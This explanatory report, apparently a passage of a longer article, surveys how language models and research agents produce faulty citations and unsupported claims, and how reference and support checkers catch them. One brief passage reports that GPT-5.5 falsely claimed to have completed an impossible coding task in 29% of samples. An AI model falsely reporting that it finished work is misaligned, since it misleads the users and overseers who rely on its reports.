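Even a low error rate adds up over a session. Suppose each citation has a 7% chance of being wrong, which is about how often Opus 4.5's references failed on HALLUHARD's research questions when it could search. If the errors were independent, the chance that 30 citations contained at least one would be:

1 − 0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.89

The session would have an 89% chance of containing at least one bad reference, and would contain 2.1 on average. Unsupported claims would be in addition to these.

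Errors in a real session are correlated, partly because a session tends to stay on one topic and errors cluster in difficult topics, as they do in a single list of references. Suppose half of all sessions concern well-known subjects, with an error rate of 1%, and half concern obscure ones, with a rate of 13%. The average rate is still 7%, but the chance of at least one error in 30 citations is 26% in the easy sessions and 98% in the hard ones. Across all sessions the chance is 62%, compared with 89% if every citation had an independent 7% chance of error. The errors are concentrated in the sessions where the user is least likely to recognise them.

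Models also cite the same work repeatedly. If the 30 citations refer to only 15 different works, and the model repeats each reference exactly, there are 15 chances of an error instead of 30. The chance of at least one error falls to 66%, but each false reference appears twice on average.

One error can make the next more likely. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this within single long replies by Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The comparison used only replies that contained both true and false claims, to reduce the influence of hard topics. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. On one test, the estimated rate of false claims rose during a reply from 63% to about 72% for the smallest model, and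 from 11% to about 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

If a false citation multiplied the risk of error in the next one by 1.71, the average number of errors in 30 citations would rise only from 2.1 to 2.2. The chance of at least one error would stay at 89%, because the multiplier applies only after a first error. The average would rise more if each error raised the risk for the rest of the session, as wrong answers did in the edited histories Sinha and colleagues used, but nobody has measured how long this effect lasts for citations.

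## What web search and research agents fix and what they leave

With web search, a model can copy a reference from a page instead of composing one from memory. On HALLUHARD's research questions, web search cut faulty references sharply but reduced unsupported claims much less. Search only supplies the pages, and the model still has to choose among them, read them, take notes and cite the right one for each sentence.

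### From query to citation

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The model writes a query | The query matches a different paper with a similar title |
| The search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts | Its index lists a page that has since disappeared |
| The model opens some of the pages | It relies on the extracts alone, the site blocks software, or a scanned PDF contains no readable text |
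| It takes notes | The notes omit a condition or add a detail |
| It drafts the answer | The draft combines findings into a conclusion that none of the sources reaches |
| It attaches citations | A citation goes missing, lands on the wrong claim or has a made-up address |

Mistakes at the last step can be hard to see. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that put PwC's three-year, $1 billion investment in AI at roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The agent cited PwC's press release, which gives the $1 billion but not the percentage. The percentage came from other pages that the agent had read but did not cite. A user who opened the link would find the $1 billion and could easily assume that the percentage was there too.

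Scholarly articles are a particular problem because publishers often block automated access. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, requested the URLs that three models' search tools had returned. Sites refused between 6.6% and 17.0% of the requests, depending on the model, and most of the refusals came from academic publishers. Nearly all of the blocked pages exist, but an agent that is also refused access may have only an extract to work from.

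### Pages that agents cite without opening

Agents often cite pages they haven't tried to open. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports by each of two agents. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). The agents opened no pages in about two-thirds of their reports. Luna worked almost entirely from the search tool's extracts, which had a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. The researchers detected page openings differently for the two agents, so the gap between 19% and 2% may not be exact.

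An extract may contain a finding without its limits. Singha Roy and colleagues call conclusions "smoothing" when they are more decisive than the cited sources support. In one example, an agent was asked how AI systems can keep learning without losing what they already know. It wrote that they should protect important parameters softly rather than freeze them permanently, although its own sources included evidence that freezing works. When given the full documents and told to match its claims to the evidence, it listed both methods.

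A judge model scored the main conclusions of each report from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table shows the share that scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and the instruction | 12% | 25% |

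For Luna, the full text and the instruction each had little effect on their own, but together they more than halved the share for both agents. An agent can't report a limitation it hasn't read, and it may omit one even after reading it. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. With ordinary web search, the share was just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

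### Dead links and invented addresses

A dead link in a cited answer may once have led to a real page, which suggests that the search engine's index was out of date, or the model may have made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch used the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from hallucinated ones in ten systems' answers to research questions in English and Chinese.

| System | Addresses checked | Dead links | Hallucinated |
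|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
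| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

None of the dead links from the four GPT-4 models had an archived copy. This suggests that these models sometimes made up addresses instead of copying them from search results, although the samples were small. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent were stale, meaning the pages had once existed, so the agent had probably found them through an outdated index.

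The researchers conclude that research agents invent more web addresses than models that search once and answer, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. An agent's design seems to matter more than the number of steps it takes. OpenAI's agent may do better because it cites only pages it has visited, but outsiders can't confirm this. All ten systems are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

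To compare fields, the researchers put 2,177 expert-written questions to three newer models. Overall, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in medicine was 5.3%. These figures include every link in the search tools' own records, whether or not the model cited it, and they combine stale links with invented ones. They are therefore better evidence about search results in each field than about how often models invent links.

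The same team wrote a program, urlhealth, that a model can call to test its links before it finishes an answer. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it. When the researchers opened a sample of these unclassified links from the original answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same proportion of unclassified links was dead after correction, the true share of dead links was one or two percentage points higher than reported.

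The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the model's final links still failed.

A model could also satisfy urlhealth by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the sentence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, 11 of them commercial. For each commercial model, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a check against the page. Some of these failures may come from the test method, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Even so, a user who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages has learned little about whether the claims are accurate.

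### The right paper with the wrong details

A scholarly reference also needs correct bibliographic details. Many researchers keep these in BibTeX, a format that stores each work's authors, title, year and other details in separate fields. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the BibTeX entries. Some papers were popular, some had few citations, and some were from 2025 or 2026, mostly too new to be in the models' training data.

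| Field | Popular | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| All nine fields together | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Overall, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were fully correct. The author figures overstate the models' accuracy because the request already contained the first author's name. Across all papers, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6% when every author's surname had to match.

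However, many of these faults were minor. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and gave a wrong or partly wrong value for 6.3%. About two-thirds of the faulty entries had only one or two bad fields, often a missing issue number or a small difference in the title. The model clearly substituted the details of a different paper in only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries.

The models searched in 97.4% of cases, so a failure to search explains few of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that a model often finds the right paper and then writes its details from memory. Consistent with this, accuracy was lower for recent papers than for popular ones, and GPT-5 was 85.1% accurate on the 49 entries it wrote without searching, nearly all of which were for popular papers. But the search tools provide no way to tell whether a model copied a detail or recalled it. Recent papers may also be harder to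 find because search engines have not yet fully indexed them.

The proposed fix, clibib, takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the existing bibliographic record, so the model doesn't have to write it. In the first version, GPT-5 and Claude searched for the paper, called clibib themselves and wrote the entry. This made 69.2% of GPT-5's entries fully correct, up from 46.1%, and 70.4% of Claude's, up from 53.0%, but the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. In the second version, a separate program fetched the record and the model only revised its earlier entry. Across all three models, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

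Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating search from revision. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison was uneven. In the first version, the models had to find each paper themselves, while in the second, the program looked it up with the web address or DOI from the researchers' dataset. The second result therefore applies best to a user who already has the right identifier and could export the record from a database instead.

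### Where a research agent goes wrong

More searching can make citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make per question. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that passed the check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links worked at every limit. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts when they combine many pages. Longer research may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

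Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that drafts the chapters. Information can be distorted as it passes from one agent to the next.

To find where errors enter, they compared each sentence with the material the agent had received, not with the original web pages. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if the material did not fully support it. If the material did support it, they looked for citation errors, in which the agent relied on uncited material, dropped the citation or cited only some of the sources it needed. A judge model made these decisions and matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 test sentences.

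| System and agent | Model | Sentences with a mistake | Final-report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q searcher's summaries | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
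| MS-Agent searcher's summaries | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit searcher's summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Summaries of a single page were fairly reliable. AI-Q's searcher summarised several pages at once and made far more mistakes, though it also used a different model.

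AI-Q's orchestrator made fewer mistakes than its researcher but accounted for most of the errors in the final report. One reason is that the orchestrator writes the report, while many of the researcher's sentences never reach it. Another is that the method for attributing errors works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore doesn't show that the material reaching the orchestrator was sound.

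The systems also failed in different ways. Citation errors made up about 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q and 99% in MS-Agent. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal codes of its own notes, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final-report errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, so Hirsch and colleagues suspect that a model's ability matters more than how the agents are organized. They did not test this by swapping models within one system.

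Some errors passed from one agent to the next and into the final report. In AI-Q, a search summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and allied countries and add them to joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this. The researcher repeated the part about databases and added links to real articles, and the orchestrator put a similar claim in the report with the same links. Both agents had represented their input faithfully. In another case, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator replaced them with a vaguer description, which made the fabrication harder to notice.

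Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple remedies on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 65% to 70%, without lowering report quality. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so chance could explain some of the gain.

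### Answers about files that never arrived

A model may also answer about a document or image it never received. An upload can fail, software can cut off a long file, a scanned PDF may have no readable text, and a link may lead to a login page. If the software doesn't report the problem, the model has only the user's request and perhaps a filename, which may be enough to produce a plausible summary.

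Researchers have studied this most directly with images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) define a "mirage" as an answer that describes a non-existent image without expressing uncertainty. They removed the images from a set of visual questions. According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), which builds on this work, the models still gave confident and often correct answers. A mirage can do more damage in a session than one invented detail, because the model may base the rest of the conversation on an image that doesn't exist.

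One explanation is that training never teaches the model how to respond when an image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the training data contain no such cases. The model therefore answers as if it had received the image most likely to accompany the question. Because people usually ask about images that show something noteworthy, the imagined image tends to show something noteworthy too. A user whose medical scan failed to upload might get a description of an abnormality.

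A correct answer does not prove that the model saw the image either. For 46% of the questions in the same study, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

Newer models can be much better at noticing a missing image. In a test by OpenAI, o3 gave confident answers about images that were not in the prompt 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, from *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that Claude wrote. They cover only images, so they do not give a rate for missing articles or contracts. The essay recommends that software tell users what it was able to read, which would reveal a failed upload even if the model did not mention it.

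Hetzscholdt's essay also describes the progress as uneven. In one external test it mentions, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

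## Checking whether a reference exists

Web search does not guarantee correct references, so someone still has to check them. Looking up one title takes a minute or two, but the 187 papers at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference, contained 9,777 references. Stringhini and Blackburn report in *Is This the Real Life?* that their program, Hallucinator, checked all of them in 22 minutes.

### The steps of an existence check

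Programs differ in their details, but a typical check goes like this:

1. Find the reference list in the document and separate the entries.
2. Split each entry into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier.
3. Normalise the title by putting it in lower case, removing punctuation and rejoining words split across lines.
4. Look up any DOI or arXiv identifier and compare the title registered for it with the cited title.
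5. Search for the title in several indexes, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
6. Score how closely each result matches the cited title and keep the best one.
7. Compare the authors on that record with the cited authors.
8. Accept the reference if the details agree. If not, search the wider web or ask a person to look.

Identifiers are worth checking even when the title is real. In one example from RefChecker, another of these programs, a DOI ends in 91 instead of 90. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) also tests whether an entry's DOI and arXiv identifier lead to the same paper, because models often mix details from several papers. It looks up each DOI in Retraction Watch, a database of about 60,000 retractions, since a paper can exist and still be unsafe to rely on.

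A checker should also distinguish "not found" from "not checked". Indexes limit how many queries they accept and sometimes go offline, so a program that treats a failed query as a missing paper will flag real references as fabricated.

### Scoring a title

A simple similarity score, which Naser used for titles, divides the number of words that two titles share by the number of different words they contain between them:

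J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of words in the cited title, and B is the set of words in the database record's title. Identical titles score 1, and titles with no words in common score 0.

Suppose a model changes "Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" to "Measuring short-form fluency in large language models". If "short-form" counts as two words, the titles share seven of their nine distinct words, so the score is 7/9, or 0.78. If a careful author cites Krishnamoorthi's "Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference: A whitepaper" without the last two words, the score is also 7/9, although the reference leads to the right paper. No pass mark can therefore accept the shortened title and reject the altered one.

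Extra rules can separate them. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, H. Kemal İlter required every important word in the cited title to have a close match in the record, which would reject the title containing "fluency". İlter also compared titles with and without their subtitles, which would allow the whitepaper to pass.

When a title is more heavily corrupted, a title search might never return the real paper. One survey that İlter audited cites "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases", which seems to be a distorted version of a paper with a similar author list. The real title begins "Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases" and continues for another eight words, none of which appear in the cited version. The full titles share only 4 of 21 words, for a score of 0.19.

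### RefChecker and four conferences

Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, describes a program that searches five indexes and then takes a closer look at suspicious references. Any of these problems is enough to trigger the second stage:

- None of the indexes contains the work.
- The reference has three or more authors, and fewer than 60% of them match the record.
- The DOI or arXiv identifier leads to a different paper.
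- The web address is broken or leads to a different paper.

A year that is off by one or a variant of the venue's name does not trigger it. In the second stage, a language model searches the web for the title, authors and venue, and rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely. In one example from the program's documentation, the model rates fabrication as likely for a reference to "Efficient Neural Network Pruning Using Iterative Sparse Retraining" because the search found no trace of the paper. In another, a reference credits "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" to Jian He instead of Kaiming He. The model rates fabrication as unlikely because the paper is real and the other three authors are right, but the program still reports the wrong name as an error.

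In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran RefChecker on papers accepted at three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and at USENIX Security. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored wrong years and venues, changes in publication status and small differences in names. Their rates are therefore lower than they would be under Shi and colleagues' rule, which fails a reference for a single mismatch.

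Likely hallucinated references usually made up less than 1% of all references. But in 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two. Some papers had five or more, and the program found likely cases even in award-winning papers. Rates rose at several of the conferences after the release of ChatGPT. One conference-wide scan cost about $0.04 per paper, so cost is no longer much of a reason to skip the check.

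These rates depend on how often RefChecker is wrong about real references. Badalova and Mayr tested it and four other programs on 104 references from three documents, after checking every reference by hand. One of the others was *HalluCiteChecker*, which Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed to run offline on an ordinary laptop. This suits reviewers who may not upload confidential manuscripts to an online AI service.

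| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the correct ones. If all the flags were ratings of "likely", this would cast serious doubt on the conference results. But Badalova and Mayr do not separate those ratings from the program's lesser warnings, so we cannot tell from their test how many of the conference cases are mistakes. The sample is also small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document.

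### The CiteAudit benchmark

CiteAudit is a much larger test. Shi and colleagues assembled one set of 3,586 correct references and 2,500 that they had altered, and a second set of 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and bibliographic records. They tested general-purpose models, GPTZero's commercial checker and their own system, which reads the PDF, compares each reference with those it has already verified, searches the web and, if necessary, consults scholarly databases. The table gives the percentage of faulty references each checker caught and the percentage of correct references it wrongly flagged.

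| Checker | Altered set: caught | Altered set: wrongly flagged | Real-world set: caught | Real-world set: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' system | 97.1 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2 | 14.2 | 75.2 | 14.3 |
| GPTZero | 72.4 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 10.6 |

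GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in the altered and real-world sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that their altered references are realistic. But its false alarm rate rose from 17% in the altered set to 47% in the real-world set. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the altered set and almost half of those in the real-world set. The correct references in the altered set came from clean database entries, while real bibliographies are full of abbreviations and missing details. A checker's score on clean references is therefore a poor guide to how often it will flag correct references in real bibliographies.

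The researchers' own system did best, but they also designed the test. The system immediately accepts any reference similar enough to one already verified, so a reference with one altered co-author might pass.

Shi and colleagues looked into the commercial models' poor results and found that the models did not reliably search even when told to. A chatbot asked to check its own references may therefore not look them up. In a small trial, Stringhini and Blackburn had two coding agents each write a survey paper and then correct any non-existent references. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its hallucinated citations from three to one. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 fixed one of its six but invented another, so it still had six.

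### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if false references are rare. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 references, of which 1% are false, and the checker catches 95% of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It would flag 95 false references and 198 real ones.

| | False | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
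| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, or about a third. There are so many real references that 2% of them outnumber nearly all the false ones. In general, if p is the share of references that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

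If 10% of the references were false, 84% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Only about 6% of its flags would be correct if 0.14% of the references were false, the rate İlter found in 50 survey papers about language models.

A checker's published scores depend partly on how many of the test references are faulty. In CiteAudit's real-world set, where 14% of the references were faulty, about 75% of the flags from Shi and colleagues' system were right. If only 1% had been faulty, about one in six of the same system's flags would have been right. A test with no correct references can't show how often a checker flags correct ones by mistake. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker tested on such a set, GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS references. It classed 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partly matching, and missed 6.

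A rule that requires two kinds of evidence, like the one in the *Lancet* audit, can keep false alarms very rare, but in doing so it misses many corrupted references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 91% of the automated system's flags were correct. With about 4,000 fabricated references among 97 million, that means roughly four false alarms per million references.

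The checker still helps the publisher in the example, because someone has to look up 293 references by hand instead of 10,000, and only 5 false ones get through. The danger is treating a flag as proof that a reference is false. Stringhini and Blackburn want conferences to reject papers with hallucinated references without review, but as conference chairs they checked every flag in Google Scholar first.

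### What causes false alarms

Stringhini and Blackburn also ran Hallucinator on the 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found false references. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and they confirmed 107 as hallucinated. The other 65 were false alarms:

| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---|
| The program misread the PDF or failed to match what it had extracted | 32 |
| The index listed different authors, or none | 23 |
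| The work was missing from every index, and a web search did not find it | 10 |

Misreadings included broken hyphenation, authors' names merged with the title, and titles merged with the journal name. Books are hard to match because an index may list the volume's editor instead of the chapter's author. Company reports are also hard to match because some records name the company and others name dozens of employees. For eight references, an index such as Crossref returned an empty author list, which the program treated as a mismatch.

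Coverage is likely to be worse outside the sciences and outside English. Naser warns that indexing and the quality of records vary across law, the humanities and scholarship in other languages. An author may translate a title that the index lists only in the original language, or spell a name differently in the Latin alphabet. Names can cause errors even among papers in English. RefChecker's documentation includes an example where the tool reports an error for "Minh-Thang Luong" because the record lists the name as "Thang Luong".

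Parsing faults also produced the "phantom" rate that İlter withdrew. The original software classed 939 of the references it extracted (17%) as phantoms. When İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files, the new check automatically confirmed 652 of the 939 as real works, and 208 matched no reference in those files. None of the 939 was fabricated. The new audit did find 13 fabricated references among 9,012, but 9 of them were in papers from which the original software had extracted nothing.

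A language model can help read reference lists in unusual formats, but it can also introduce errors. Russinovich warns that GPT-4o may hallucinate DOIs while reading the list, so a checker could flag a DOI that the author never wrote.

### What checkers miss

A false reference can escape detection because it resembles a real one. The first pass classed eight of İlter's 13 fabricated references as partial matches, a category that mostly contained real papers, because their titles were close to those of real works. Two had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so a reader who followed the link would have found a real paper on the right subject. Comparing authors produced 67 suspects, of which only 4 were fabricated, and it could not work when the altered title no longer led to the original.

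Other false references go undetected because an index already lists them. Stringhini and Blackburn found some in Google Scholar, which had picked them up from AI-generated papers on arXiv, and Zhao and colleagues also report such entries in their audit. These entries have no text to open, but neither do those for some genuine older works, so a missing PDF does not prove that a reference is false. One hallucinated reference in a conference submission was so plausible that the researcher named as its author, who was helping to run the conference, had to check their own list of publications.

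### Filters that need no index

Naser tested two ways to screen references without looking them up. Both rely on the idea that a model produces a real paper consistently but a different false one each time. The first filter keeps a reference only if several models give it for the same prompt. Of the titles given by only one model, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. The second filter gives one model the same prompt three times. Of the references that appeared only once, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

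These filters are easy to run, but they favour well-known papers. Someone researching an obscure subject may need a paper that only one model produces, and the filter would discard it.

They also cannot detect errors that models share. Models from the same company may have learned from much of the same text. Measured the same way as the title score above, the titles from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an overlap of 0.54, while most pairs of models scored between 0.15 and 0.25, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence that a reference exists than agreement between models from different companies. Samsonau notes that Xu and colleagues found the same false reference in 16 papers. If several models learn it from those papers, they may all repeat it. Naser's agreement filter also compares only titles, so it would pass a real paper that every model credits to the wrong person.

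Naser also trained a small program to recognise false references from their form alone. False references tended to list fewer authors than real ones, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Given one false and one real reference, the program would rate the false one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. For models whose references it had not seen in training, the average was 83%, and for Kimi K2.5 it was only 67%. The program can therefore help a user choose which references to look up first, but it is not accurate enough to replace looking them up.

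## Checking claims against sources and reading a model's uncertainty

A cited work may exist but not support the claim attributed to it. People misreported sources long before language models did. Samsonau cites Mogull's 2017 review of 15 studies, which put the share of citations that misreport their source at 14.5%. A support check compares each claim with its source to find such errors. If the source is unavailable, researchers can instead look for signs of the model's uncertainty about the claim.

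### The steps of a support check

Suppose a report says that a drug "lowers blood pressure in adults, works within a week and has no serious side effects", and cites one clinical trial for the whole sentence. A support check goes like this:

1. Split the sentence into claims that make sense on their own. This one contains three, and each has to name the drug, because "works within a week" means little by itself.
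2. Find the passages in the cited trial that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.

If the trial found no change until the fourth week and never mentioned side effects, it contradicts the second claim and does not address the third. The first claim is harder to judge if the trial tested only men over 60, because the evidence then covers only some adults. For cases like this, *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which describes a citation-checking system, uses a separate verdict for claims that overstate what a paper found. It also separates irrelevant papers from those that are on the right topic but lack the evidence. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) deliberately included a citation of the latter kind in *FACTUM*. They cited Shakespeare for a claim about how citations inspire trust, which looks plausible because the Sonnets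 explore trust, and admitted it at the end of the paper.

Programs usually find passages with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Samsonau's program compares the embedding of each claim with those of the sections in the cited paper. A language model then judges whether the closest sections support the claim. If the model finds no support, the program picks out specific sentences and tries again. Checking a paper with 50 references, 30 of which the program can download in full, takes about 800 model calls and up to 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The program cannot read the other 20 works unless the user supplies them.

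### Why search extracts mislead

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method from 2024, checks claims against short extracts from Google search results, without opening the pages themselves. A model splits an answer into claims and writes a search query for each one. It searches up to five times per claim, taking earlier results into account, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that relying on extracts can lead SAFE to reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. For example, an extract that reads "the drug reduced symptoms" might come from a sentence that begins "We found no evidence that".

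SAFE also accepts support from anywhere on the web, so a true claim can pass even if the cited paper does not contain it. SAFE agreed with Fan and colleagues' two student checkers on content 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the judge that opens the sources, a difference of roughly seven claims.

Even with the full text, a checker can miss or misread a number in a table. The number can't be interpreted without its row and column headings, and software that extracts text from a PDF may separate it from them. A table cell also contains few words, so a search by meaning may rank it below a paragraph that discusses the subject without giving the figure. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns each PDF page into an image and has a model transcribe it. It then looks for gaps in the numbering of headings, equations and figures, which would suggest that the model misread or skipped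 something.

Long documents also make it harder to establish that a paper doesn't address a claim. A checker can stop as soon as it finds a sentence that supports the claim, but it has to check the whole paper before concluding that no passage addresses it. A program that reads only the most relevant passages can't do this.

### Claims that the source never mentions

Models also have trouble recognising missing support when given the whole source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the short explanations that American lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A model wrote accurate claims from the decisions and then created false versions. Some contradicted the decision, for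 instance by reversing the outcome, and others added a plausible detail missing from the decision, such as a precedent it never cites.

| What the decision does | Judged supported | Judged contradicted | Judged not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicts the claim | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Does not address the claim | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The models wrongly accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address, more than three times the share of contradicted claims they accepted. The rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the real examples that the artificial claims imitate.

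One cause is that models rely on information from their training. Several accepted a claim that an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", although the decision gives only the number of the law that the defendant broke. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the text. But the description of the law is accurate, and a lawyer could reasonably say that the decision supports the claim, so the 15.4% may include some defensible answers.

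Only 8 of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven models, so asking several models and comparing their verdicts should catch many of the errors.

A support check's flags may also be right more often than an existence check's, because unsupported claims are much more common than non-existent references. Suppose 145 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, in line with Mogull's estimate, and all of them are of the harder kind, which the source does not address. A checker with the error rates in the table would flag about 123 of them and 19 supported claims, so about 87% of its flags would be right.

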